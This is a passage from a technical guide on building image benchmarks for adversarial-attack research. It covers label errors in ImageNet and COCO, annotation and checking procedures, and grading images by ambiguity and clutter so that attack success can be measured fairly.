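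The 20% includes labels that are true but incomplete. Without them, about 9% of labels are wrong by the experts' figures, and roughly two thirds of those are on unflagged images. A builder who checks only the images that a model flags could therefore miss most of the mistakes.

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, collected new labels for the validation set and thought that they had "largely remedied" the errors. Volkov and colleagues tabulate the results of earlier audits, so it is possible to compare them using one definition of a wrong label:

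| Audit | Images | No valid label | Only other labels valid | Original label wrong | Several valid labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *From ImageNet to Image Classification* | 10,000 | 3.2% | 14.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| Beyer and colleagues | 50,000 | 6.3% | 9.1% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Volkov and colleagues | 50,000 | 3.8% | 8.3% | 12.1% | 33.3% |

Another 2020 audit, by Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, works out at only 4.5% on 20,000 images.

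Some of the variation comes from the annotators. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* used untrained workers, who had to pick the most likely label for each object. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, which are hard to tell apart without training, so some of the 14.8% are probably the workers' mistakes.

The 12% error rate applies to one careful set of class definitions and could change under another. Volkov and colleagues preferred to rename a class when its photographs did not match its name, which makes some wrong labels right. For example, Kisel and colleagues report that almost every photograph in the class "black-footed ferret", a rare wild species, shows a domestic ferret. Nearly all of those labels are wrong, but most would become right if the class were renamed "domestic ferret".

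### Wrong labels in derived sets and in COCO

Volkov and colleagues also estimated error rates of 4.8% to 14.8% for six other collections that use ImageNet's classes, without relabeling the photographs. They took the images on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, a model that matches images with text, gave the same answer, and counted how often that answer contradicted the label.

Sometimes both models are wrong. On ImageNet's own images, their shared answer differed from the new labels 2% to 5% of the time, depending on the classes. After subtracting this rate, the estimated share of wrong labels ranges from 2.0% (for ImageNet-R) to 12.2% (for ImageNet-A). The subtraction assumes that the two models make the same mistakes as often on ImageNet as on the collection being checked. This is doubtful for ImageNet-A, the "Natural Adversarial Examples" collection, because its photographs were chosen to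 be difficult.

For COCO, the best evidence comes from POPE, a test of whether vision-language models report objects that are not in a picture. POPE asks questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?" about 500 COCO photographs, and takes the correct answers from COCO's annotations. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, checked these answers again, with two people agreeing on "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" for each:

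| COCO's annotation | Confirmed | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object present | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| Object absent | 94.0% | 1.7% | 4.3% |

COCO's workers recorded a scooter as a motorcycle and parsley as broccoli. Most of the objects they missed were barely visible, such as people behind glass. COCO provisionally accepted a category if even one worker marked it, which probably helps explain why wrongly recorded objects outnumber missed ones. POPE uses only photographs with at least three annotated objects, so the labels on pictures with fewer objects may be better.

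The corrections changed the ranking of the 17 models that Neuhaus and Hein tested. InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth, and the larger InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. The larger model answers "yes" less often. Under the old labels it missed 254 of 1,500 objects, but under the corrected ones it missed only 78 of about 1,180, so many of its supposed misses were correct answers or unclear cases. The top twelve models had been within 1.5 points of each other, so fairly small corrections could reorder them.

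The low error rate for absent objects makes it easier to choose targets for targeted attacks. In POPE's questions about randomly chosen objects that COCO had not marked, the object was present 0.3% of the time and ambiguous another 1.3%. For objects that often appear alongside those in the picture, the figures were 2.2% and 7.3%. A kettle is thus a safer target for a photograph of a horse than for one of a kitchen, but people should check the image in either case.

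### How the question changes the answer

*From ImageNet to Image Classification* asked workers whether a photograph contained a named object, as ImageNet originally had, but tested about 14 possible labels for each of 10,000 validation images. Nine workers judged each label separately. For nearly 40% of the images, they accepted another label at least as often as the original. Even when people saw only one object in a photograph, workers often accepted as many as ten classes for it.

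The researchers then showed other workers the most plausible labels for each image side by side and asked them to choose one label per object and identify the label of the main object. These workers chose far fewer labels. In 650 of the 2,156 photographs with several objects, most workers picked a main object that differed from the original label. In some of these photographs, workers agreed that a pickelhaube, a spiked German helmet, was present but considered the military uniform the main object.

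A suggested correction can also mislead people. Northcutt and colleagues describe a photograph of a camel spider that ImageNet labels "tick". Their classifier suggested "scorpion", and the crowd workers accepted it. On the same sample of flagged images, experts rejected both labels 10.6% of the time and the workers 6.4%. The experts knew more and spent 67 seconds on an image instead of 5, which explains part of the difference. Some of the rest may be anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an answer already suggested.

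### A checking procedure

A set that uses everyday words can avoid much of this by asking checkers to name the object first. Each checker sees the same resized photograph that the models will receive and types one everyday word for the main object, without seeing any label or anyone else's answer, including a model's. The ImageNet audits offered candidate labels because nobody can keep 1,000 classes in mind, so they provide good reasons for free naming but did not test it directly.

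The yes/no questions come afterwards, on a separate screen. One asks whether the proposed truth label is true of the picture, and another asks whether the assigned target is present. An invented record for a photograph with the proposed label "mug" and the target "kettle" might look like this:

| Checker | Free name | Is there a mug? | Is there a kettle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | mug | yes | no |
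| B | cup | yes | no |
| C | mug | yes | not sure |

The builder can keep "mug" as the truth label and add "cup" to the accepted label set. The third checker may have noticed something in the background that looks like a kettle, so the photograph needs a different target. If the builder had asked only whether there was a mug, all three checkers would have given the same answer and the builder would have missed both problems.

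Checkers need the "not sure" option because a forced guess looks the same as a confident answer. Volkov and colleagues built an annotation tool that let annotators mark an object as uncertain and list its possible classes, and the team returned to these objects later. Some photographs will stay uncertain. One shows white cream on a person's skin that could be body paint or sunscreen, and the festival in the background makes body paint more likely but not certain.

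Instructions for handling doubt can also bias the results. Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*, had people check suspicious ImageNet labels against the answers of two classifiers. If checkers could see the object a classifier had named but could not judge the recorded label, they had to mark the label as wrong. This counts some uncertain labels as errors, so it is better to record doubt as a separate answer.

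The team also needs a lead annotator to settle recurring questions, such as whether a toy gun is a gun. COCO's annotators were inconsistent about whether a teddy bear counts as a bear, and Neuhaus and Hein had to drop such cases because they were ambiguous. Volkov and colleagues had seven annotators, one of whom led the work throughout. They kept class definitions in a shared table and discussed difficult cases in a group chat.

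The labellers had to keep changing the rules as they met new cases, so they began a second pass to apply the final rules to images they had already labelled. For a set of 1,000 images, it would be easier to test and revise the rules on 50 photographs before labelling the full set.

A mistake in a shared definition affects every image in its class. Checkers who discuss a photograph are no longer independent, so each person should submit answers before any discussion.

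Control images, whose correct answers the builder already knows, reveal careless checkers. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* showed workers grids of 48 photographs, at least five of which were already known to have the label being checked. The researchers discarded about 10% of the completed grids, mainly because workers had selected too few of these controls. But a worker who selected every photograph would pass this test, so a builder also needs controls for which the right answer is "no", preferably with a wrong but plausible label, such as "wolf" for a husky.

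As another control, Volkov and colleagues secretly gave several annotators the same images and compared their work. This shows where annotators differ, and it also revealed cases the guidelines did not cover.

The builder should publish every individual answer, including those given before any discussion. Northcutt and colleagues found a clear replacement label for 1,428 images when three of five workers had to agree on it, for 960 when four had to agree, and for 468 when all five did. With the individual votes, readers can apply a stricter rule without repeating the work, and the spread of votes can help grade the images by ambiguity.

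All this is practical for a small set. At the experts' pace of 67 seconds per photograph, three people who each review 1,000 photographs would spend about 56 hours in total.

### How many checkers

Suppose that 12% of the proposed labels are wrong, and that each checker accepts a wrong label 20% of the time and a right one 95% of the time. The builder keeps an image only if all three checkers accept its label. If their mistakes are independent, the share of all images that pass with a wrong label is

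0.12 × 0.2³ = 0.00096

and the share that pass with a right label is

0.88 × 0.95³ ≈ 0.754

About 0.13% of the remaining images (0.00096 / 0.755) therefore have wrong labels. The checkers also reject about 14% of the correctly labelled images, so the builder has to start with more photographs than the final set will contain.

Assuming that checkers make errors independently is a strong assumption, because some wrong labels look right to nearly everyone. One ImageNet photograph is labeled "Saharan horned viper" but shows a sidewinder. The two snakes evolved separately to look almost the same, and non-experts can hardly tell them apart. Volkov and colleagues confirmed the correction with a reverse image search, which traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist based in Utah. Three non-expert checkers who saw only the picture would probably all have accepted the wrong name.

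Suppose that a quarter of the wrong labels are look-alikes of this kind, and that each checker accepts them 90% of the time. The share of images that pass with a wrong label is now

0.09 × 0.2³ + 0.03 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.0226

which leaves about 2.9% of the remaining labels wrong. Adding checkers does little to help:

| Checkers who must all accept | Labels still wrong, no look-alikes | Labels still wrong, a quarter look-alikes | Images kept, with look-alikes |
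|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% | 5.1% | 88% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 2.9% | 78% |
| 5 | 0.006% | 2.5% | 70% |

Using five checkers instead of three removes only 0.4 percentage points of error and discards another 8% of the original images. An expert who knows the species would remove much more error. If the expert reviewed the look-alike classes and accepted only a tenth of the wrong labels that passed the three checkers, about 0.4% of the labels would still be wrong. Volkov and colleagues cite work by Van Horn and colleagues on bird photographs, which found that one expert's label was better than the average of ten crowd labels.

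Expert checks can change the results considerably. Kisel and colleagues tested models on 159 expert-relabelled photographs from four weasel-family classes. The original label agreed with the expert's on 112 of them (70%). GPT-4o's accuracy was 64% by the original labels and 84% by the expert's when it chose from the full list of classes. Some photographs may be hard even for an expert, because domestic ferrets descend from European polecats and the two can interbreed.

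Annotators without specialist knowledge can use reference collections. Volkov and colleagues had their annotators consult iNaturalist, a website with expert-verified photographs of wildlife. The simplest solution is to use a broader label where the study allows it. The label "snake" is correct whichever of the two desert snakes the photograph shows.

### What agreement statistics can show

Cohen's kappa measures how much two checkers agree beyond what chance would produce. Fleiss' kappa extends this to a larger fixed number of checkers per image, and Krippendorff's alpha also allows for missing answers.

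In the example without look-alikes, two checkers would agree on 87.8% of images and have a kappa of 0.49. With the look-alikes, they would agree on 88.2% and have a kappa of 0.44. Neither statistic changes much, even though the set's final error rate is more than twenty times higher with the look-alikes. Two people who make the same mistake count as agreeing, so high agreement does not prove that the labels are right.

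Agreement statistics are useful for revealing unclear instructions. If checkers agree on most classes but not on "cup" and "mug", the builder probably needs to merge those two classes or define them. The useful figure is agreement before discussion. The experts who worked with Northcutt and colleagues agreed on 77% of images at first, then settled the other 23% together, so their agreement afterwards was 100% by definition.

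### Letting models help

People also make mistakes that a model can help them find. Kisel and colleagues asked annotators to re-examine images for which they had rejected the original ImageNet label. For each image, the annotators saw their team's earlier labels, the original label, and the answers of GPT-4o and a second model, in random order and without their sources. GPT-4o had disagreed with the team's labels on about 1,500 of the images. Of these, the annotators adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own for 52.6% of the images with one label and 49.5% of those with several.

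They also decided that their earlier label had been completely wrong in about half of the disputed single-label cases. The disputed images were unusually difficult, but the completely wrong labels affected less than 2% of the 31,250 photographs in the study.

The case study by Volkov and colleagues does not establish their conclusion that people and models together label images better than either alone, though the conclusion is plausible. The annotators decided which answers were right after seeing the models' suggestions, and no independent expert checked their decisions. Hiding the models' names stops annotators from deferring to a famous model, but the suggestions can still influence them.

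The case study also shows why the models under test should not help to verify the labels. GPT-4o's accuracy on the reviewed images rose from 34% to 55% after the annotators saw its answers. Some of that increase comes from genuine corrections and some may come from anchoring, but it is impossible to tell from the scores how much each contributed.

Northcutt and colleagues may have had a similar problem. They compared 34 classifiers on the 1,428 images for which workers had accepted a replacement label. ResNet-18, the worst of the 34 by the original labels, became the best by the new ones, and ResNet-50 rose to second place. They suggest that the larger models had learned more of ImageNet's labelling mistakes. But a ResNet-50 classifier had suggested every replacement label, which probably favoured ResNet-50 and its smaller relative ResNet-18.

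Using a model only to choose which labels people check can also introduce bias. If 120 of 1,000 labels are wrong and the model under test has learned to repeat 40 of them, people who check only the labels it disputes can find the other 80 but will never see those 40. The 40 mistakes stay in the set, and a second model that names all 40 objects correctly loses four percentage points of accuracy.

Hao and colleagues sensibly used one pair of classifiers to find suspicious labels and another pair to measure accuracy afterwards. Of the labels that only their method flagged, people judged about two thirds to be faulty. The second pair's combined accuracy was 90.1% on the original images and 96.3% after cleaning.

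However, different models are not necessarily independent. Kisel and colleagues found that classifiers trained on ImageNet tend to struggle with the same classes. If cleaning removes correctly labelled photographs that one pair of classifiers misread, it probably also removes many that the other pair would have misread. The checkers in the study by Hao and colleagues also saw the classifiers' answers next to the recorded label and could consult chatbots, although they were instructed to decide for themselves.

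It is safer for people to finish their free naming and yes/no answers before they see any model's suggestions. A model that the study will not test can then flag possible mistakes, and people can review the flagged labels along with a random sample of the rest. The builder should name the model and keep the earlier answers, so that anyone who later tests that model or a closely related one can see which labels it influenced.

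## Grading images by ambiguity and clutter

Ambiguity and clutter can both make people hesitate over a photograph. In an ambiguous photograph, they don't know what to call the subject, such as a wet brown animal that could be an otter or a beaver. In a cluttered one, such as a photograph of a crowded desk, they don't know which object to name. A builder who combines ambiguity and clutter in one difficulty score cannot tell afterwards which of them affected an attack.

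### Measuring disagreement about the name

Vote entropy measures ambiguity from the names that people give independently. If pₖ is the share of people who gave the k-th name,

H = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

H is 0 when everyone agrees and rises as the answers spread over more names. If seven of ten people write "otter" and three write "beaver", H is 0.36 + 0.52 = 0.88 bits.

| Votes of ten people | Entropy (bits) |
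|---|---|
| 10–0 | 0 |
| 8–2 | 0.72 |
| 7–3 | 0.88 |
| 8–1–1 | 0.92 |
| 5–3–2 | 1.49 |

Entropy is slightly higher for an 8–1–1 vote split than for a 7–3 split, although more people agreed on the most common name, so a cut-off should also use the number of people who gave that name. Synonyms need merging before calculating entropy, because five votes for "sofa" and five for "couch" give one bit of entropy even for a clear picture.

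Entropy also rises when people name different objects in the same image. Half may write "desk" and half "monitor", even though everyone can identify both. Asking two questions separates ambiguity from clutter. Ten people say what the main object is, then ten others see that object outlined and name it. The second set of answers measures ambiguity, and the first helps to measure clutter.

### Selection frequency and ImageNetV2

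Selection frequency, the share of workers who select an image as belonging to a given class, takes less effort to collect because workers don't have to think of a name. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) showed crowd workers grids of 48 images with the definition of one class and asked them to select every image that belonged to it. At least ten workers saw each image.

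The team used this measure to build three versions of ImageNetV2, each with ten images per class, from a single pool of Flickr photographs. MatchedFrequency approximates the selection frequencies of ImageNet's validation images, Threshold0.7 contains images that scored at least 0.7, and TopImages contains the ten highest-scoring images in each class. The researchers also removed wrong labels by hand. The accuracy changes below are averages over many models, relative to the original validation set. The ResNet-50 scores come from *Visual Recognition with Deep Nearest Centroids* (2022).

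| Version | Average selection frequency | Change in accuracy | ResNet-50 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | 0.73 | −11.8 points | 63.3% |
| Threshold0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points | 72.7% |
| TopImages | 0.93 | +2.1 points | 78.1% |

The choice of version changed average accuracy by about 14 points, although all three had correct labels and came from the same pool. That is about as large as the differences between nearly all the convolutional networks in the study.

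The drop on MatchedFrequency was puzzling because its images had scored slightly higher than ImageNet's (0.73 against 0.71). Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to noise in the votes. With about ten workers per image, a doubtful photograph can score well by luck. The Flickr pool probably contained more doubtful photographs than ImageNet, which had already been filtered, so more of its high scores were due to luck.

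When Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each image, the average was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. Both were higher than before, probably in part because the team screened its workers. After correcting for the noise, they estimated that only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

Noise can similarly mislead a builder who sorts images into tiers. Suppose a pool has 500 photographs that everyone would give the same name and 500 for which one person in five would choose another word. If three people label each image, about 256 of the second group get a unanimous vote, because 0.8³ is 51%. About a third of the images with unanimous votes would then come from the group that people disagree about. With ten people per image, that share falls to about 10%.

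The strength of a unanimous vote as evidence that a photograph is clear also depends on the pool. If only 100 of the 1,000 photographs were clear, about half of those with a 10–0 vote would be unclear photographs that got it by chance. A unanimous vote is therefore stronger evidence in a carefully filtered collection than in the results of a raw web search. The builder can check the tiers by having new people vote on a sample from each.

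Selection frequency, like ImageNet's original check, measures only how readily people accept a proposed label. For a photograph of a monitor on a desk, both "monitor" and "desk" could score 1.0.

### How long people need to look

Minimum viewing time is how long people must see an image to recognise what it shows. *How hard are computer vision datasets?* measured it for 4,771 images of household objects from ImageNet and ObjectNet. Each image appeared for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for 10 seconds. A patterned mask then replaced it to stop further visual processing, and the viewer chose one of 50 object names. Seven people saw each image at each duration, and the image's minimum viewing time was the shortest duration at which more than half of them chose the right name.

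Both collections contained few hard images, in nearly the same proportion. This was surprising because models do much worse on ObjectNet, with its unusual angles and backgrounds. A collection can therefore be much harder for models without being harder for people.

Viewing time does not measure ambiguity. In a smaller laboratory test, people were nearly 100% accurate after ten seconds, even on the hardest images. They needed time to recognise an object that was badly lit, partly hidden or an unusual example of its kind, but then agreed on what it was. Viewing time also does not reflect clutter, because the researchers cropped every photograph around its object.

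With only seven people per duration, the results for single images are noisy. If 40% of all viewers could recognise an image at 100 milliseconds, a majority in a group of seven would still recognise it 29% of the time. The number of wrong answers across all 42 viewings of an image is less noisy, and the study used that count to plot the spread of difficulty. Testing a few hundred images costs hundreds of dollars, so a builder could afford to run timed tests on a sample from each tier.

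### Measuring clutter

The simplest measure of clutter is the number of things in the picture. COCO's annotations include this count, and its photographs contain an average of 3.5 categories each. Photographs in PASCAL VOC, an older collection of everyday scenes, average 1.4, according to *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes* (2021).

Counting categories is a better way to grade clutter than counting individual objects. In ReImageNet, Volkov and colleagues tag an image "crowd" when it contains five or more objects of the same class. Nine of the ten models they tested did slightly better on the 1,931 single-label images with only this tag than on single-label images overall. A picture of a field of sheep contains many objects, but they all fit the label "sheep".

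Counting categories does not show how prominent each object is. A spoon at the edge of the frame counts as much as a person in the middle, and objects outside the collection's category list do not count at all. ReImageNet's "dominant" tag helps because annotators could give it to any number of objects in an image, based on what they noticed immediately and not on size alone. One dominant object suggests a plain picture, while two or more from different classes suggest competing subjects. Annotators differ over what to tag, so people should still check the image themselves.

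In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) asked eight observers how many categories each of 300 ImageNet images contained and whether there was a main one. The number of categories correlated at −0.37 with the models' average accuracy. Accuracy was 64% on images with a clear main category, 44% where observers answered "maybe" and 37% where they saw none. Some of this drop probably comes from scoring against ImageNet's single labels, which counts a model as wrong if it correctly names another object in the picture.

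Counting any object in the image as a correct answer can hide the effect of clutter. In the re-annotation by Kisel and colleagues, Qwen3-VL's free answers were correct on 73.6% of single-label images and 78.7% of images with several labels, where more answers counted as correct. A test of clutter therefore needs to measure how often answers name the subject, as well as how often they are correct.

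The subject's share of the frame is another useful measure. COCO's outlines give it more accurately than boxes do, since the box around a bicycle includes a lot of background. However, a small share doesn't always mean a cluttered image, since a gull in an empty sky may fill only 3% of the picture.

Very small subjects cause a separate problem for attack studies. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) points out that an attack limited to a small total change to an image may still cover a small object completely. If people can no longer see the object, the model is right not to report it. Setting a minimum size for the subject makes this less likely.

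A subject is occluded when something else hides part of it. COCO's outlines trace only the visible part, so they do not show how much is hidden. A checker can estimate whether none of the subject is hidden, less than a quarter, or a quarter or more. This estimate does not record which part is hidden, and hiding a cat's head matters more than hiding its tail. Occlusion can also make a subject ambiguous, so it should have its own entry in the record.

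Feature congestion, a measure of clutter from research on human vision, needs no annotations. A program calculates how much colour, contrast and edge direction vary within each small region, then combines the results for the whole image. A messy desk scores high and a bare wall scores low. But a gravel path also scores high, even if the only object on it is a red ball.

Some measures combine several kinds of difficulty. *How hard can it be?* (2017) recorded how long people took to decide whether a given kind of object was present in each of 11,540 PASCAL VOC images. This search time can reflect the number of objects, their size and position, and occlusion, so it is a good check on a clutter grade but does not show why people took longer on a particular image.

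Removing an object's surroundings tests their effect more directly. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) reports that models did about 20–30% better on isolated objects than on whole scenes. But cropping also enlarges the object in the model's input, so this gain reflects both the larger object and the reduced clutter.

### Why the tested models should not set the grades

Grading images by how many models misclassify them takes little work. Meding and colleagues did this with 11 very different models on ImageNet's validation images. They called 46.0% of the images "trivial" because at least 10 of the models classified them correctly, and 11.5% "impossible" because at least 10 got them wrong. Only the remaining 42.5% could be much use for telling the models apart.

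Item response theory, which test designers developed for exams, turns such results into a difficulty score for each image. Its simplest form gives the probability that model j answers image i correctly as

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θⱼ − bᵢ))

where θⱼ is the model's skill and bᵢ the image's difficulty. Software estimates both from a table of right and wrong answers. A model with a skill of 1 has an 88% chance on an image of difficulty −1, 50% on one of difficulty 1 and 12% on one of difficulty 3. Recht and colleagues used a very similar formula to illustrate how models could keep the same order when every score falls on a harder test set.

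The method gives little information about the easiest images, because if every model gets an image right, the data put no lower limit on its difficulty. ImageNet has many such images. The simple formula also assumes that the same images are hard for all models. A more flexible version adds a parameter for how sharply each image separates strong models from weak ones.

Grading image difficulty by the tested models' own scores makes a study of attacks circular. Suppose an attack succeeds exactly when a model's first choice leads its second by less than 30 percentage points. If the builder calls those images "hard" and the rest "easy", the attack will succeed on every hard image and no easy one, even if people find the two groups equally clear.

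Ozbulak and colleagues found a correlation of 0.58 between the ratio of a model's top two probabilities and the number of successful PGD transfers, and −0.64 between the ratio and the size of the change needed. The ratio measures how close a model already is to changing its answer, so these correlations do not show that images which are hard for people are easier to attack.

Using other models to grade the images only partly solves this. Meding and colleagues found that networks with different designs and training settings still made many of the same errors. Grades from models also go out of date as models improve. Under the conditional rule, almost no "impossible" images would be eligible, so the hardest tier would be nearly empty.

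People's grades will still be related to models' errors. When Meding and colleagues showed people one image that was trivial for models and one that was impossible, people picked the trivial one 81% of the time. That relationship is an experimental finding, whereas grades taken from models would be related to models' errors by construction.

### A four-tier scheme

Combining low and high ambiguity with low and high clutter gives four tiers. The cut-offs and expected accuracies below are invented starting points for a set drawn from COCO, and the builder should try them on about 100 photographs first.

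| Tier | People giving the subject the same name | People choosing the same main object | Other categories present | Expected clean accuracy | Images needed for 250 eligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 or 1 | 95% | 264 |
| Cluttered | 10 of 10 | 6 or more | 4 or more | 80% | 313 |
| Ambiguous | 5 to 7 | 10 of 10 | 0 or 1 | 60% | 417 |
| Ambiguous and cluttered | 5 to 7 | 6 or more | 4 or more | 45% | 556 |

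Ten other people name each image's subject, its main object, from an outline. If at most seven of them agree, the entropy of their votes is at least 0.88 bits. Images that fall between the cut-offs, such as those with an 8–2 vote or three other categories, go into a reserve. Leaving them out makes it less likely that a few stray votes put an image in the wrong tier.

The subject should fill between 10% and 40% of the frame in every tier, so that cluttered images are not also the ones with tiny subjects. No more than a quarter of the subject may be hidden. The unambiguous tier has additional admission rules, including that the whole subject must be visible.

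The quotas add up to 1,550 photographs. Drawing equal numbers from each tier would leave too few eligible images in the harder tiers, because models make more mistakes there before any attack. The quotas should also spread each truth label across the tiers as evenly as possible. If the unambiguous tier were mostly cats and the ambiguous tier mostly kitchen tools, a difference in attack success could come from the subjects rather than the ambiguity.

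The ambiguous tiers will be the hardest to fill. According to *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, collecting images by quick agreement among annotators tends to remove hard images, so the builder may have to search for them. If the fourth tier has too few images, the other three still allow clutter and ambiguity to be tested separately, each against the unambiguous tier.

Three invented photographs show how the grading works:

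| | Mug on a table | Dog in a living room | Animal in a river |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main object chosen | mug 10 | dog 8, person 2 | the animal 10 |
| Names for the outlined subject | mug 7, cup 3 | dog 10 | otter 5, beaver 3, seal 2 |
| Entropy after merging synonyms | 0 | 0 | 1.49 |
| Other categories | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Subject's share of the frame | 20% | 12% | 15% |
| Tier | Unambiguous | Cluttered | Ambiguous |

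Without merging "mug" and "cup", the first photograph would have an entropy of 0.88 and fail the test for the unambiguous tier.

Images that people often mislabel need a scoring rule. For example, an expert may confirm that an animal is an otter, though three of ten people called it a beaver without any attack. If an attack on 100 such images changes 60 answers, and 40 of the new answers are names that people also gave, its success rate is 60% against the truth label and 20% if all the people's names count as correct. Ambiguity could therefore seem to help an attack under one rule and hinder it under the other, so a study should report both rates.

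### Testing whether the tiers work

The builder can check that the harder tiers are harder for people by asking participants who took no part in the grading to name the main object in a sample of images from each tier, and recording whether they give the truth label and how long they take. Accuracy should be highest and answers fastest in the unambiguous tier. In the cluttered tier, people may take longer but still be accurate.

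When people have unlimited time, they may look longer at hard pictures, which can hide a difference in accuracy. *SATBench* (2022) deals with this by training people to answer at a fixed time, which changes from one block of trials to the next. The images come from ImageNet, and people sort them into 16 everyday categories such as "dog" and "chair". The same method would show whether accuracy at, say, half a second falls from one difficulty tier to the next.

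If people do equally well on two tiers, the cut-offs haven't separated easy images from hard ones. The builder should revise them before anyone runs an attack, so that the attack results don't influence the grades.

Researchers then need to measure attack success separately in each tier. *AdvScene* (2026) takes a similar approach to adversarial patches, which are printed patterns placed in a scene, by reporting success for each range of viewing conditions instead of one average. It also reports "attack gain", which leaves out failures that would have happened without the patch.

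The choice of rule can create or hide a trend across tiers. Suppose the do-nothing baseline is 5% in the unambiguous tier and 40% in the hardest one, and an attack changes half of the correct answers in both:

| Measure | Unambiguous tier | Hardest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Raw success rate | 52.5% | 70% |
| Raw rate minus the baseline | 47.5% | 30% |
| Conditional success rate | 50% | 50% |

The attack was equally effective on correct answers in both tiers, and only the conditional rate reflects this. The raw rate suggests that difficulty helps the attack, and simple subtraction suggests the opposite. The conditional rate may still understate how much difficulty helps an attack, if it does, because the images that a model gets right in the hardest tier are probably the easier ones there.

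With 250 eligible images per tier and success rates near 60%, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two tiers is about 8.6 points. Detecting a smaller difference would require more images.

### Evidence that harder images are easier to attack

There is little direct evidence that ambiguity or clutter makes images easier to attack. The best evidence is about viewing time. *How hard are computer vision datasets?* found that much smaller changes were enough to fool a ResNet-50 network when people needed longer to recognise the image. It counted only images that the network classified correctly before the attack, so existing errors cannot explain the result, as they might in the earlier experiment on recognition time. But the test used only one network and cropped photographs, and it did not measure how much people disagreed about what to call the subject.

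The evidence on clutter is mixed and comes mostly from object detectors, which label every object they find in a picture. In *ADC* (2021), attacks tended to succeed less often when images contained more objects. Each attack had to change one object's label and pass a check that the objects made sense together, such as a car in a car park. The paper suggests that more objects made it harder to keep the scene consistent.

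*Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection* (2021) found that attacks succeeded more often when they used more "helper objects", other objects in the scene that make the false label more plausible. Most of the gain came from the first few helper objects, and success levelled off at four or five. This shows that context can help an attacker who controls it, but not that cluttered photographs are easier to attack in general. Neither result is much evidence about a model that has to name a single subject.

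Texture offers some indirect evidence. *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks* selected 434,337 Flickr photographs that three classifiers all labelled correctly. Only 15,554, or 3.6%, kept their correct labels on all three after a PGD attack with a budget of about 2.5 on the 0–255 scale. Using only measures of texture, a simple program could tell these resistant images from the others 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Images with larger differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels tended to be easier to attack.

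That could mean busy pictures are more vulnerable, but the resistant images were spread very unevenly over the classes, and 396 of the 1,000 classes had none, so the program may have learned partly which textures go with which subjects. Liang and colleagues also found that photographs with smooth subjects were easier to attack, which seems to contradict the texture result. Both could be true if detail in the background helps an attack and detail in the subject hinders it. Measuring feature congestion separately inside and outside COCO's outlines would test this.

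*Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples* (2019) criticised an earlier comparison of indoor and outdoor attacks for not controlling for other objects in the scene, and said that scene complexity needed its own study. The later detector studies did not examine scene complexity for single subjects. The cluttered and unambiguous tiers would make such a study possible, since people agree on the subject's name in both.

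Clutter might make a vision-language model's answers miss the subject more often without making them false more often, because more answers are true of a busy photograph.

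## Unambiguous subjects as the test of an attack claim

If an attack changes a model's answer from "otter" to "beaver" on a photograph of a wet brown animal, it may only have moved the model from one reasonable answer to another. A change from "horse" to "toaster" on a clear photograph of a horse is plainly an error, which is why a standard set keeps its clearest images in a separate tier.

### The argument in steps

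1. Every careful person who sees the clean image gives the same answer and is certain of it, so the right answer is not in doubt.
2. The model gives that answer too, so it can recognise the subject in this photograph.
3. The attacker changes the pixels within the budget, and people still give the same answer with certainty. The right answer has therefore stayed the same.
4. The model now gives a different answer, and that answer is false.

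If a model labels an unambiguous photograph correctly before an attack and incorrectly afterwards, it has made a new error that an unclear picture can't explain. With an ambiguous photograph, though, the new label, say "beaver", may be one a careful person would have chosen anyway. Success on such images still shows that the attack can change a model's answers, but it is weaker evidence that the attack can make the model wrong.

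Even with a clear photograph, researchers need to query the model repeatedly and test random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbation, because the model's answers may vary on their own and random noise might change them too.

Ambiguous or mislabelled images are common enough to matter. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017), researchers attacked ResNet-101 using photographs it had labelled correctly, drawn from 20 ImageNet classes, then showed crowd workers the network's new labels. The workers agreed with 22% of them, often because the named object was in the picture. People accept suggested labels easily, so the workers would probably have given fewer of these labels unprompted. *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) ranked the images in CIFAR10 and SVHN by how badly models did on them under attack. Most of the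 hardest images were ambiguous or even mislabelled, and most of the easiest looked typical of their class.

People who set out to find images that fool models also tend to find ambiguous ones. For the CATS4ML challenge, participants submitted unaltered photographs with labels they expected models to get wrong. *Is a picture of a bird a bird* (2023) reports that only 61.5% of the submissions got a clear yes or no from people, even though a clear answer required only two thirds of the raters to agree. Of the 6,564 clear cases, 710 fooled all six models tested.

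Clear subjects do not protect current models from attack. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) includes an attacked photograph of a panda that commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all described as a dog. The example is hand-picked, so it shows that such errors happen but not how often.

### Clear to people or resistant to attack

People and models should both classify nearly all the clean images in the unambiguous tier correctly, but the images should not be chosen for their resistance to attack.

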